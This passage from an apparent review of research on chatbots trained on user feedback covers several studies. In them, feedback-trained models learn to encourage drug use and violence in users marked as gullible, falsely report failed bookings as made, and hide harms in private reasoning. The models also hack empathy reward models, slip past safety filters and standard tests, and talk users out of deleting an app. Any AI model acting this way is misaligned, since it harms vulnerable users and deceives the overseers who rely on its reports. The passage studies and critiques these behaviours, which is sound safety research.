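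DeepSeek-V3 played the users in both training and testing. The result therefore shows that the chatbot learned to please upset users simulated by DeepSeek-V3, including ones it had not met in training, but not that real people would feel better. Wang and colleagues call the emotion score "verifiable" because it follows from a fixed procedure with written reasons. This makes the score easier to inspect, but people can check every step and still not know whether the score matches what someone would feel. Wang and colleagues do report that the score correlates strongly with a psychological questionnaire about relationships and with ratings of empathy.

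How the chatbot could earn its reward depended on each person's hidden wish. In 66 of the 500 training scenarios, the person believed they had done nothing wrong and wanted the chatbot to agree. In another 57, they wanted sincere praise for what they had done, so about a quarter of the scenarios rewarded agreement or praise. Others rewarded candour. In 66, the person wanted help reflecting on their own part in what happened, and in another 66 they wanted a critical analysis of the underlying problems. A chatbot could learn from this to tell who wants candour and who wants comfort. That is a useful skill, but people who only want to hear that they are blameless may be the ones who most need candour.

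Praise became more common during training, and so did replies that the researchers classify as deep empathy. This category includes agreeing with the user's view and sharing a story from the supporter's own life. A chatbot has no such life, so any story of that kind would be false. The paper doesn't report how many replies contained one.

Wang and colleagues also built a stricter simulated user, who hid their wishes more carefully and responded well to 33% of supportive replies instead of 52%. Chatbots trained with this user did worse, even when tested with strict users. On the strict test, the version that reasoned first scored 44.7 when trained with the strict user and 59.6 when trained with the easier one. The researchers suggest that a chatbot learns little when almost nothing it tries works. That is plausible, but the result gives developers a reason to train with users who are easily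 pleased.

### Happy customers without their bookings

A chatbot that books hotels and restaurants makes the difference between pleasing people and serving them easier to measure, because software can check whether it completed the task. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*, trained one with simulated customers. At each turn, the chatbot wrote several possible replies, and the simulator predicted the emotion that each would cause. A positive emotion counted as 1, a neutral one as 0 and a negative one as −1. The reward for a reply was

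$$\frac{m - \bar{m}}{\sigma}$$

where $m$ is its emotion value, $\bar{m}$ is the average for all the replies, and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. A reply earned reward for pleasing the customer more than the alternatives did.

A separate reward depended on whether the conversation achieved the customer's goal. The table compares training on each reward alone with training on both. Errors are details that a reply left out or made up.

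| Training | Tasks completed | Average customer emotion | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only, with emotion labels | 54.7% | 0.342 | 1.50% |
| Then the emotion reward | 49.0% | 0.404 | 2.19% |
| Then the task reward | 56.9% | 0.339 | 1.89% |
| Then both rewards | 58.0% | 0.352 | 1.71% |

When the chatbot was trained on the emotion reward alone, the simulated customers were happier but got fewer of their bookings, and the chatbot made more errors. Feng and colleagues suggest that a reply can please the customer even when its information is invented or incomplete. This is another case of partial observability, since a customer wrongly told that the hotel has parking has no reason to be unhappy until they arrive.

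The result was different when the researchers repeated the experiment with a weaker model, Phi-3.5. The emotion reward alone raised task completion from 47.5% to 49.8%, although errors also rose. So training on emotion doesn't always make a chatbot worse at its job, but nothing in the reward prevents that.

Unlike studies that used only simulated users, this one also had paid online workers try the chatbot. They rated their feelings at 4.22 out of 5 after using the version with both rewards, and 4.05 after the version with no emotion training. They thought the first version had given them everything they asked for 91% of the time, and the second 88%. With about 100 ratings per version, these differences could easily be due to chance. The workers did not try the version trained only on emotion, so we don't know whether real people would also have been happier with fewer bookings. They also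 wrote much shorter messages than the simulated customers, so the simulator was unrealistic in that respect.

The averages don't show how the conversations changed. The chatbot with both rewards asked for clarification in 73% of conversations, up from 53%, which is often what a good assistant should do. It also ended 22% of them warmly, up from 10%. These endings resemble Meta's goodbyes, but here the task reward also rewarded the chatbot for finishing the task first.

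### Accurate reward models that fail in training

Developers usually judge a reward model by how often it picks the better answer in data it hasn't seen. *Echo-N1* suggests that this poorly predicts how well the model will resist reward hacking. The paper compared two ways of rewarding empathy. One reward model gave each reply a single score. The other wrote out its reasoning and awarded a point only if the reply was better than a reference answer. The paper also compared two judges of whether a reply sounded human. One judge saw the whole conversation, and the other saw only the reply.

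| Reward model | Accuracy on unseen data | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy, single score | 98.0% | To write as much as possible |
| Empathy, reasoned comparison | 93.3% | Steady improvement in reward |
| Human-likeness, reply only | 90.8% | To sound natural while making little sense |
| Human-likeness, whole conversation | 89.5% | A better balance of naturalness and coherence |

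In both comparisons, the more accurate reward model led to worse hacking. The accuracy figures for empathy aren't quite comparable, because the reasoning model was marked correct only if it chose the right answer with the pair shown in both orders. Even so, a reward model can be accurate on existing answers and still be hacked, because training steers the chatbot toward new answers that the reward model overrates.

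The single-score model had learned from data in which the better answers were usually longer, so it favored long answers. This worked well on the test, where longer answers often were better. Once the chatbot's training began, its replies grew to the maximum length within a few steps. Giving the same model a reference answer for comparison delayed the problem from about 3,000 training samples to about 4,000. Replacing its scores with a simple yes or no also delayed the problem, but neither change prevented it.

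The reasoning model held up better, but the developers base this partly on its reward rising smoothly, which can also happen when a chatbot slowly learns something undesirable. Wang and colleagues similarly argue from the absence of unusually long replies that their chatbot did not hack its reward. That rules out the trick described in *Echo-N1*, but not flattery, which can be brief.

In a final test with 30 difficult simulated users, *Echo-N1*'s chatbot succeeded with 14, while the model it started from succeeded with none. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the conversations. Gemini had also written many of the graded replies used to train the empathy reward, as well as the reference answers the chatbot had to beat. Human annotators checked some of this material, but the chatbot may still have done well partly because it had learned to write the kind of replies Gemini rates highly.

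### Whether a simulated user removes the risk

*Echo-N1* criticizes the simulator that Wang and colleagues used because the same agent plays the user and scores the chatbot. It gives the two jobs to separate agents and doesn't tell the one playing the user how the judge will score the chatbot. This should make it harder for a chatbot to raise its score by influencing the user, but it doesn't help if the judge scores flattery highly.

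Simulation does remove one risk, since nobody gets hurt while the chatbot experiments. It also lets designers use information that a real user wouldn't have. In the booking experiment, software could check every reply against the customer's goal, and rewarding success at the task made up for much of what the emotion reward missed. A designer could likewise let a simulated person follow some confident but wrong advice, discover the mistake a month later, and lower the reward. The emotion scores here don't do this, and Wang and colleagues' conversations end after at most ten turns, before the advice has any consequences.

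Without such additions, most of the risk moves into the simulator. The chatbot can learn to exploit a language model's predictions of what people like, and any weaknesses the designers wrote into the simulated characters, rather than real users' weakness for praise. Designers can read and change the characters' hidden wishes, which they can't do with the public. But they will only know what to change if they test the trained chatbot on real people and check whether its advice was good as well as whether people enjoyed it.

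## How a model learns to manipulate the users who can be manipulated

In Tencent's experiment, simulated users wanted different things, and the chatbot could earn more reward by working out what each one wanted. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when some users want encouragement to do something dangerous, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They call a user gameable if harmful or deceptive behaviour can get positive feedback from that user. In their simulations, a chatbot trained on user feedback learned to recognize gameable users and encourage them, while still giving everyone else sensible advice.

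### The training loop

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already been through safety training. They then repeated this cycle until users' satisfaction stopped rising:

1. The chatbot holds thousands of conversations with simulated users. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had written about 128,000 different openings, so no opening comes up twice in a run.
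2. A language model playing the user rates each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. The rest play no part in training.
4. A method called Kahneman–Tversky Optimization makes the chatbot more likely to write replies like the first group and less likely to write replies like the second.
5. The updated chatbot starts a new round of conversations.

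This method trains the chatbot on individually rated replies, which suits the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that companies collect. The chatbot receives no instruction in this cycle to manipulate anyone. It finds better-rated replies only because its replies vary at random and some please the user more.

### Four settings

The researchers first made every user gameable. The table shows how simulated users rated the chatbot before and after training in each setting.

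| Setting | Before | After | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 4.3 | 8.6 | To encourage drug use, theft and violence |
| Booking help | 2.9 | 8.3 | To claim that failed bookings had succeeded |
| Advice on risky actions | 8.4 | 9.5 | To leave out the dangers |
| Political questions | 6.8 | 9.6 | To agree with any view, however extreme |

In therapy talk, the chatbot is given notes about a user and a message about a problem such as gambling or anger. When one user, a chef who had survived an overdose, wondered about taking a little heroin before a food critic's visit, the trained chatbot called it a great idea.

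In the booking-help task, the booking tool always fails, and the user can't see the error message. When one couple wanted a table for their anniversary, the chatbot told them it had reserved one, although the restaurant's system was down.

Users who ask about risky actions are undecided. For example, a transplant patient asked whether it was safe to skip a dose of the drug that stops the body from rejecting the new organ, and the chatbot suggested taking a break from it. A language model then predicted whether the patient would act on the advice. In this setting, users who take the risk always enjoy it, so they tend to rate the rest of the conversation highly.

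In the political setting, a user hinted that violence is sometimes necessary for change. The chatbot agreed enthusiastically and cited Stalin as an example of what force can achieve.

These ratings measure how pleased the users were. The researchers separately measured how much harm the chatbot did, mostly by having another model, GPT-4o-mini, judge the conversations. Harm increased in all four settings within a few rounds of training.

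Bad behaviour sometimes spread to settings the chatbot had not trained on. After training only on advice about risky actions, it also lied consistently about bookings, and its booking rating rose from 2.9 to 7.7. But training on political questions lowered that rating slightly, to 2.5, so the spread depends on what the chatbot has learned.

### When only 2% of users are gameable

Not every user of a therapy chatbot wants encouragement to use heroin, so the researchers repeated this setting with mixed populations, in some of which only 2% of users were gameable. The other 98% gave good ratings when the chatbot advised them against the harmful behaviour.

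The notes about each user contained a clue to whether that user was gameable. They described gameable users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and everyone else as independent. After training, the researchers gave the chatbot the same message from two versions of a restaurant owner named Mateo, who had shouted at his staff and his wife and wanted to control his anger. The chatbot helped Mateo explore the causes of his anger when the notes described him as willing to do so, but told him to yell more often when they described him as believing its advice was infallible.

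The ratings show why training favours this split. A chatbot trained only on gameable users got a rating of 8.61 from them but 1.42 from the others, while the untrained model got 4.30 and 6.79. In a population where 98% of users dislike encouragement, encouraging everyone would therefore sharply lower the reward. The policy that earns the most reward is to encourage only the gameable users.

An average over all users barely registers the change. With 2% gameable users, the average rating before training was

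$$0.02 \times 4.30 + 0.98 \times 6.79 \approx 6.74$$

and afterwards it was

$$0.02 \times 6.50 + 0.98 \times 7.14 \approx 7.13$$

A developer would see satisfaction rise by about 0.39 points. Only 0.04 of that comes from gameable users, and the rest comes from a real improvement for everyone else.

Average harm can be just as uninformative. Suppose 2% of users are gameable, and the chatbot gives harmful replies to 90% of them and to nobody else. Then 1.8% of all conversations are harmful, and someone who reads 50 at random has about a 40% chance of finding no harmful ones. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week in April 2025, and 2% of them would be 10 million people.

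How easily could a chatbot do this with real users? It would need to be fairly sure that a user is gameable before encouragement paid off. By the ratings above, encouragement gains 4.31 points with a gameable user and loses 5.37 with anyone else. If the probability that the user is gameable is $q$, encouragement pays when

$$4.31\,q > 5.37\,(1 - q)$$

which means that $q$ must be above about 55%. To raise the probability from 2% to 55%, a clue would have to be about 61 times as common among gameable users as among the rest. The notes in the experiment could be that clear because the researchers had them written for the purpose. Real clues are usually weaker, though milder encouragement would also cost less when the chatbot guessed wrong.

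The researchers also tested other clues in populations where half the users were gameable. In one version, gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the chatbot learned to encourage the gameable ones even faster than with the original notes. In the two hardest versions, the opening messages differed only subtly or not at all, so the chatbot had to learn more from the user's next reply. It still gave harmful replies to 75% of gameable users and 20% of the others. But when half the users are gameable, a slight clue is enough to raise the probability that a user is gameable above 55%, so these experiments don't show whether a chatbot could find a rare group from subtle clues.

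The researchers' forum summary of *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* argues that the number of gameable examples probably matters more than their share. A model can learn about Paris even if Paris makes up a tiny part of its training data. A company with millions of users would have plenty of examples, which would help a model discover weak clues but wouldn't make those clues more reliable.

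### Adding safety training and filtering the data

The researchers tried two ways to keep the benefits of user feedback without the harm. The first was to mix in standard safety data, in which people had marked which of two replies was better. This barely helped, even when that data made up as much as 75% of the training data.

The second was to have GPT-4o-mini check the conversations and veto harmful ones before training. The researchers tried a general instruction, a long list of principles and a five-point scale of harm. They also tried adding the vetoed conversations to the thumbs-down examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version worked best in every case, and none solved the problem.

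The filter failed in two ways. In therapy talk and political questions, the judge caught most of the harmful conversations, yet the chatbot still learned to produce them. In therapy talk, the judge eventually vetoed almost every conversation. The forum post suggests that the chatbot extrapolated from the mild examples that remained. For example, a lorry driver might say he needs cigarettes to stay alert. A reply that sympathizes without mentioning his health might pass the filter and get a better rating than one that urges him to quit. Training then moves the chatbot towards sympathy, and after several rounds it may go further than any reply it learned from.

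Deleting bad examples may not be enough to make feedback safe, because the remaining examples can all be acceptable and still teach the model harmful behaviour. But a judge that recognizes the final behaviour could block it before it reaches a user. According to the forum post, this works fairly well in therapy conversations and on political questions.

The judge missed much of the bad behaviour in booking help and advice on risky actions. With bookings, this happened even though the judge could see the failed tool calls and had been told that hiding errors was deception. The chatbot stopped claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it began talking people out of booking. One user wanted a film festival pass but worried that the subtitles would be tiring. The chatbot agreed that they could be and suggested trying a shorter film or a trailer first, without mentioning that the booking tool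 had failed.

Subtler manipulation can be harder to correct. A couple falsely told that they have a restaurant reservation will discover the lie when they arrive, but someone the model talks out of going to a festival may never learn that there was a technical fault. Carroll (2024), in the talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, compares fixing such behaviours one at a time to whack-a-mole. As long as the feedback rewards manipulation, removing one form leaves the model with an incentive to find another.

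### What standard tests missed

The researchers ran three public tests on the trained models. The first measures how much a model's answers to quiz questions change when the user suggests an answer. The second measures how much its feedback on a piece of work changes when the user says, for example, that they like it or wrote it. In the third, the model tries to complete each unfinished sentence 25 times, and the score is how often at least one of the 25 completions is toxic. Lower scores are better on all three.

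| Model | Quiz answers | Feedback on work | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk with safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking help | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Advice on risky actions | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Political questions | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

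Two of the models look somewhat worse than the original on some tests. The model that targets 2% of users looks the same as the original, and the one that lies about bookings has identical scores. The model with added safety data looks safer than the original on every test, although the safety data did not reduce its harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. A company that relied on these tests could wrongly conclude that its safety training had worked.

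One reason is that the test questions don't contain the clues that set off the behaviour. A quiz question has no notes describing a user who believes everything the chatbot says. In the comments under the forum post, one of the researchers guessed that adding such notes to the test questions would reveal much more sycophancy and toxicity. That would be an easy improvement, but testers would have to know or guess which clues matter, and they wouldn't think to test an arbitrary one, such as the user liking red.

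A language model could also inspect replies to the kinds of messages used in training. This could expose open encouragement of drug use, but it would probably miss the subtler steering, as the filter did. Outside testers may also lack access to those messages.

### What the models wrote in their reasoning

Williams and colleagues trained a model on therapy conversations in which 10% of users were gameable. They also asked it to write out its reasoning in a private scratchpad before it replied, which it had not done during training.

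One user, Pedro, had been off methamphetamine for three days and was thinking of taking more to stay awake at work. When the notes described him as too dependent on the chatbot, the model reasoned that Pedro needed the drug to keep his job and planned to avoid mentioning its harms. When the notes said he was open to other ways of managing stress, it planned to remind him of the dangers and help him get through the week without it.

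The model nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. The researchers call this motivated reasoning, after people's habit of finding reasons for what they already want to do. They tested it with an invented user whose notes said that thousands of doctors were certain methamphetamine would kill him. In one reply, the model concluded that the doctors were wrong. Only one of its 20 replies advised him against taking the drug.

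Open talk of exploitation was rare. In one scratchpad, the model wrote that its motive was to keep control over the user's life, but the researchers had instructed it to keep asking why it wanted each goal until it reached the root of its motivation. They used this extreme prompt because milder ones produced vague answers, but it may have encouraged dramatic ones. Written reasoning also doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer.

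The scratchpads would still be useful to a human overseer. Anyone who read a plan to hide the harms of methamphetamine would know something was wrong, however kindly the model explained it. An automatic monitor that looked only for hostile motives could miss the plan.

### Whether this counts as manipulation

Researchers have no agreed definition of manipulation, even of one person by another. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) identify four features that a definition might use: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

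An AI system has an incentive to influence someone if doing so increases its reward in training. The rise in the trained chatbots' ratings shows that they had this incentive. They also learned to act on it. A system may never learn to do so, which is why an incentive alone isn't evidence of manipulation.

Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Carroll and colleagues argue that influence a person knows about is persuasion if they accept it and coercion if they don't. The false bookings are clearly covert. Therapy talk is less clear, because Mateo can see that the chatbot is telling him to yell. But he can't see that it would have advised him differently if its notes had described him as less trusting. That seems covert enough to matter, since most people would want to know this before taking the advice.

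Influence harms a person if they would have been better off without it. No real person suffered in these simulations, but someone who followed the advice about heroin or transplant medicine could die. Harm is harder to establish in the political setting, where the chatbot mostly repeats views the user already holds. Those replies are better described as extreme sycophancy, unless they make the user's views more radical.

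Intent is the hardest feature to establish. Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects an objective. The scratchpads contain such plans, but those plans may not have produced the replies. The two versions of Mateo show that the behaviour was systematic, but a learned habit could be systematic too. For example, a model could learn to encourage people who like red without reasoning about why this works.

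These models therefore meet the definition, at least in therapy talk, booking help and advice on risky actions, if it requires only incentives, covertness and harm. If it also requires intent, the evidence suggests that they meet it but is not conclusive. The same uncertainty applies to "deception", which Carroll and colleagues treat as a special case of manipulation. Most definitions of deception require an intention to create a false belief, though Lang and colleagues' account of deceptive inflation does not. Whether the model has intent matters little to a user left without a hotel room, but it matters more for predicting what the model will do when its usual trick stops working, because a model that plans can look for another.

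### How far the results apply to real users

The most obvious objection is that the researchers built what they found into the simulation. They told the model playing a gameable user to want encouragement, and they made the booking tool fail every time. In the booking setting, they even told the chatbot that users wouldn't know about an error unless it mentioned one. Unsurprisingly, training then rewarded encouragement and silence about errors.

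Williams and colleagues accept that parts of their setup are unrealistic and that it can't show how common such behaviour would be in real use. But they argue that the risk requires only a small minority of users to give this kind of feedback. They find this plausible because users can give good ratings to responses that flatter them, contain errors they don't notice, or have consequences that appear only later. A few users may also reward harmful behaviour on purpose.

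This reply is partly convincing. The setup did not guarantee the experiment's most useful findings. The model's safety training stopped working within a few rounds, the filter failed even when it detected the harm, and standard tests missed the result. But the targeting depends on how well a model can identify gameable users, and the simulated clues were probably clearer than real ones.

The lack of real users is a harder objection to answer. The researchers say that repeatedly releasing such a chatbot to real people would be expensive and possibly unethical. They also cite the study in which RLHF made wrong answers more convincing to human evaluators. A model usually has no information about a paid evaluator, so it can exploit only weaknesses that most evaluators share. A chatbot with notes on its users can exploit each user's particular weaknesses, so the researchers consider that study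 a conservative guide to what user feedback could do. But the study's questions were about facts and code, so it provides no direct evidence that a model would target vulnerable people.

The main model was also small. The researchers found the same increase in harmful behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, so the result is unlikely to be specific to Llama, but even the largest of these is small by 2026 standards. The researchers expect stronger training methods to make manipulation more effective. A more capable model would probably also be better at recognizing vulnerable users, although better safety training might make it harder to train the model to harm them. When the researchers tried conversations of up to ten turns, training became unstable and harm did not increase significantly, so the experiment can't show how a model might influence someone over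 months.

Williams and colleagues also note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm happened on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. This is concerning, but it is weak evidence that the training caused the harm, since these platforms may also attract more vulnerable users, or their models may have had weaker safety training to begin with. OpenAI did not report whether the April 2025 version of ChatGPT treated vulnerable users differently from other users.

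A company could investigate this without experimenting on anyone by attaching different notes about the user to the same message, as Williams and colleagues did with Mateo, and comparing the model's replies before and after training on feedback. If the advice to users described as trusting got worse while the advice to everyone else stayed the same, that would be much stronger evidence than any simulated population can provide.

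## When the system changes the person who gives the feedback

In Williams and colleagues' simulations, chatbots learned to find users who already had a weakness for encouragement. A chatbot that talks with someone for months might also create such a weakness. If it praises every chapter a novelist shows it, she may gradually stop wanting criticism, and praise will then earn a thumbs-up more reliably than it did at first.

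Standard training models a person's preferences as one fixed reward function, so it cannot represent the system changing those preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) finds that when developers apply such methods to people whose preferences do change, training can reward a system for changing them, including in ways those people may not want.

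### A writer with two sets of preferences

Carroll and colleagues replace the single reward function with a family of them,

$$R_\theta(s, a, s')$$

where $s$ is the situation, $a$ is what the system does, and $s'$ is the situation that follows. The new element is $\theta$, the person's state of mind, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The same reply can be worth a lot to a person in one state and little to the same person in another, and the system's behaviour affects which state comes next.

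The paper's main example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he became a conspiracy theorist. The novelist's case has the same structure. Suppose she shows the chatbot a chapter every day. Praise leaves her wanting praise the next day, and candour leaves her wanting candour. With made-up numbers, she values each reply like this:

| Her state of mind | Candid reply | Praise |
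|---|---|---|
| Wants candour | 6 | 2 |
| Wants praise | 1 | 9 |

She starts out wanting candour. Ten days of candid replies score 60 points. Ten days of praise score 83, with 2 points on the first day and 9 on each day after that. Over $T$ days, candour totals $6T$ and praise totals $2 + 9(T-1)$, so praise is ahead from the third day. A system trained to raise the total would flatter her on the first day, when she dislikes it, because she will be easier to satisfy afterwards.

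Carroll and colleagues consider simple cases in which a person has two states of mind and can switch from the first to the second but not back. They prove that a system that plans far enough ahead will favour the switch if the person's average reward after it is higher than the best the system could achieve without it.

If we add the scores to get 83, we assume that 9 points from a writer who wants praise are worth more than 6 from a writer who wants candour. That is questionable, because someone who is easier to please isn't necessarily better off. A company that counts thumbs-ups makes the same assumption, probably without noticing.

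### Which preferences should count

That sum used her preferences on each day to judge that day's reply. It could instead use her preferences from the start, or from the end, to judge all ten days' replies.

| Preferences used to judge | Ten days of candour | Ten days of praise |
|---|---|---|
| Hers on each day | 60 | 83 |
| Hers at the start | 60 | 20 |
| Hers at the end | 60 | 90 |

The system has the most freedom to change the writer when it is judged by her preferences at the end. Praise then scores best even if there is only one exchange, because she judges it after it has won her over. Carroll and colleagues think ordinary RLHF resembles this standard, since people judge a reply after it has affected them. They compare recommender systems trained on clicks to the day-by-day standard. Both comparisons simplify how these systems work.

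Her initial preferences favour candour only because of when the chatbot met her. If developers had recorded her preferences after a month of flattery, the same standard would permanently favour praise. If she later began to want candour again, the system would score highest by flattering her until she stopped wanting it. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. They also imagine a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of a user who approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought. It would keep encouraging those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

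Serving someone's original wishes can also make them miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life. A system that served that ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there after he came to regret it.

Preventing the system from planning ahead would help with the novelist but make clickbait more likely. If the chatbot considered only today's reply, it would give her candour for as long as she wanted it and would have no reason to start changing her. But clickbait gets a click today and loses the site some of the reader's trust, and a system takes that loss into account only if it looks further ahead.

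Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards. Each one either risks rewarding unwelcome influence or is so cautious that the system's only acceptable option is often to do nothing.

### Socioaffective alignment

*Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* argues that this problem will grow as AI systems remember their users and act on their behalf. Users are likely to feel closer to such systems, and people are more willing to take advice from someone they feel close to. The paper defines socioaffective alignment as aligning an AI system with a person's goals while accounting for how the system and the person influence each other.

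According to the paper, a relationship can change both what a person wants and how they perceive what they are getting. The novelist might start to want praise, or she might still want candour but start to mistake praise for it. Either change would raise the chatbot's ratings.

Social reward hacking, in which a system uses social cues to raise its reward while harming the user in the long term, can exploit both. The reward might come from longer conversations, more personal disclosures or better ratings. A system can increase it by flattering people or using emotion to stop them from leaving. Replika's companion chatbots have tried to talk users out of deleting the app. The paper compares this to a failure of corrigibility, which means letting people modify or shut down a system without resistance. A system may not need to argue, because people who would grieve for it are reluctant to switch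 it off. Users of companion apps have reported heartbreak after policy changes and grief when a service closed.

The paper then poses three dilemmas. The first is whether a companion should give people what they want now or challenge them if that would help them later. For instance, it might deliberately make it harder to hand over a task so that the user keeps the skill. The second is how people can make their own choices when a system has helped to shape their preferences. The third is that a chatbot can ease loneliness, but someone used to a companion that never disagrees may find it harder to compromise with friends.

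To address these conflicts, the paper calls for long-term studies of real people, formal accounts of when a system has influenced someone, and oversight tools that would help users spot patterns they would reject if they knew about them. It doesn't propose a formula for resolving the conflicts. Its evidence is largely theory, anecdotes and older research, so its argument depends heavily on whether experiments find that chatbots do change people in these ways.

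### Advice that takes the user's side

A single conversation can change how people judge their own behaviour. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied advice about personal conflicts. They first gave 11 leading models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Readers had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models took the poster's side in 51% of cases on average.

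The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict like those on the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn chat with a model set up to respond in one of these two ways. The table shows the estimated effect of the sycophantic version, in points on a seven-point scale.

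| | First imagined conflict study | Second imagined conflict study | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the advice | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for more | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic adviser more. When they wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who received disapproving advice apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received sycophantic advice.

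The advice had therefore just changed the judgement of the people who gave the higher ratings. This is why the standard based on final preferences is so permissive. Participants often described the sycophantic models as objective, fair or honest, which suggests that at least some of them hadn't asked for flattery and didn't recognize it. They probably missed it partly because the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often.

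Telling people that an AI wrote the advice didn't reduce its effect on their judgement, although they rated it lower than participants who thought it came from a person. A warm, humanlike style didn't change the effect either, so making chatbots sound colder probably wouldn't reduce it.

The experiments had no neutral adviser, so some of the difference may come from disapproval making people feel guiltier, as well as from approval making them feel justified. Cheng and colleagues found that people often read neutral replies as approval, which makes a neutral comparison difficult. In the real conflicts, the chatbot heard only one side, so some participants who became less willing to apologize may have had nothing to apologize for. The imagined conflicts avoid this problem because forum readers had already reached a verdict on them. All three experiments measured people's views around the time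 of a single piece of advice, so they can't show whether people who receive flattery for weeks come to want more of it.

### A month with a friendlier chatbot

Kirk, who led the paper on socioaffective alignment, went on to run a longer trial. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 adults in the United Kingdom talk to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions a month later.

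The chatbot was Llama-3.1-70B, an open model. To control how much it sought a relationship, the researchers used a steering vector, a fixed pattern that can be added to or subtracted from the model's internal activity at different strengths. Adding the pattern made the chatbot joke and claim to have feelings and personal experiences, while subtracting it made the chatbot cold and formal. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five strengths, to conversations about either personal matters or British politics, and to a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations.

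The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones over the month, in points on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

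The fourth and fifth rows come closest to the novelist's example. The researchers assigned the chatbots at random, so the last row is good evidence that a system's manner can change what people want from AI. The change was modest, and the researchers found no such effect a month after a single conversation.

But the participants differed from the novelist, who enjoys praise more and more. In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking chatbot 11 points more engaging than the other kind. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired of the friendly versions and warmed to the formal ones. Meanwhile, their sadness at parting grew, especially in the last week, when they were about to lose the chatbot. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a split between "wanting" and "liking", a pattern psychologists also study in addiction.

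How good the friendly chatbot looks therefore depends on what a company measures. Ratings from first conversations would make it look much better than it seemed a month later. The lead would disappear after about 11 more sessions if it kept shrinking at the same rate, though the trend might not continue. A company that rewarded a chatbot for people's intention to come back would still favour the friendly version.

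Attachment and demand for future companionship were also strongest at a moderate dose, half the maximum steering strength, while the most effusive version put some people off. The researchers estimate that the median model released in 2025 behaved like one with a steering strength of 0.28, below the 0.5 at which attachment peaked. Training models to be slightly warmer could therefore increase attachment.

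Kirk and colleagues also compared how each person's enjoyment and sadness at parting changed over the month. Both rose for 45% of participants. For 23%, sadness rose while enjoyment fell, which the researchers treat as a sign of developing dependency. The relationship-seeking versions produced about one extra case of this pattern for every 23 people, and one for every 11 among people who also talked about personal matters. These people didn't have a clinical diagnosis, and someone can be a little sad to lose a chatbot without depending on it.

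### Comfort, loneliness and null results

Relationship-seeking chatbots improved people's mood straight after a conversation by about 2.5 points more than formal ones did, though this benefit shrank over the month. They had no detectable effect on lasting well-being compared with the formal versions. The difference was 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) on a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general well-being, and 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10) on loneliness and social connection. These intervals are narrow enough to rule out all but small average effects, so the trial gives little support to claims that warm chatbots cure loneliness or that they harm the average user within a month.

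After a month, people who talked about personal matters scored slightly lower on emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than people who talked about politics. Compared with the group that had only one conversation, the politics group had improved and the personal group hadn't changed. This suggests a missed benefit more than direct harm, though the researchers didn't randomly assign people to a month of conversations or a single one. Whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations didn't affect people's well-being and had little effect on most other outcomes, which is mild evidence against the expectation that personalisation would do much to deepen these relationships.

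Kirk and colleagues cite more favourable studies, which report better mood, less loneliness and even relief from suicidal thoughts among people who use AI companions. The trial doesn't contradict them, because it assigned a cross-section of adults to short conversations with a general-purpose chatbot. People who seek out a companion because they are lonely, or who use a system designed for therapy, may gain more. But people who choose companion apps differ from people who don't, and the most vulnerable users may face harms that don't show up in an average. In the survey before the trial, 33% of participants said they had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so daily.

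### What users approve of in real conversations

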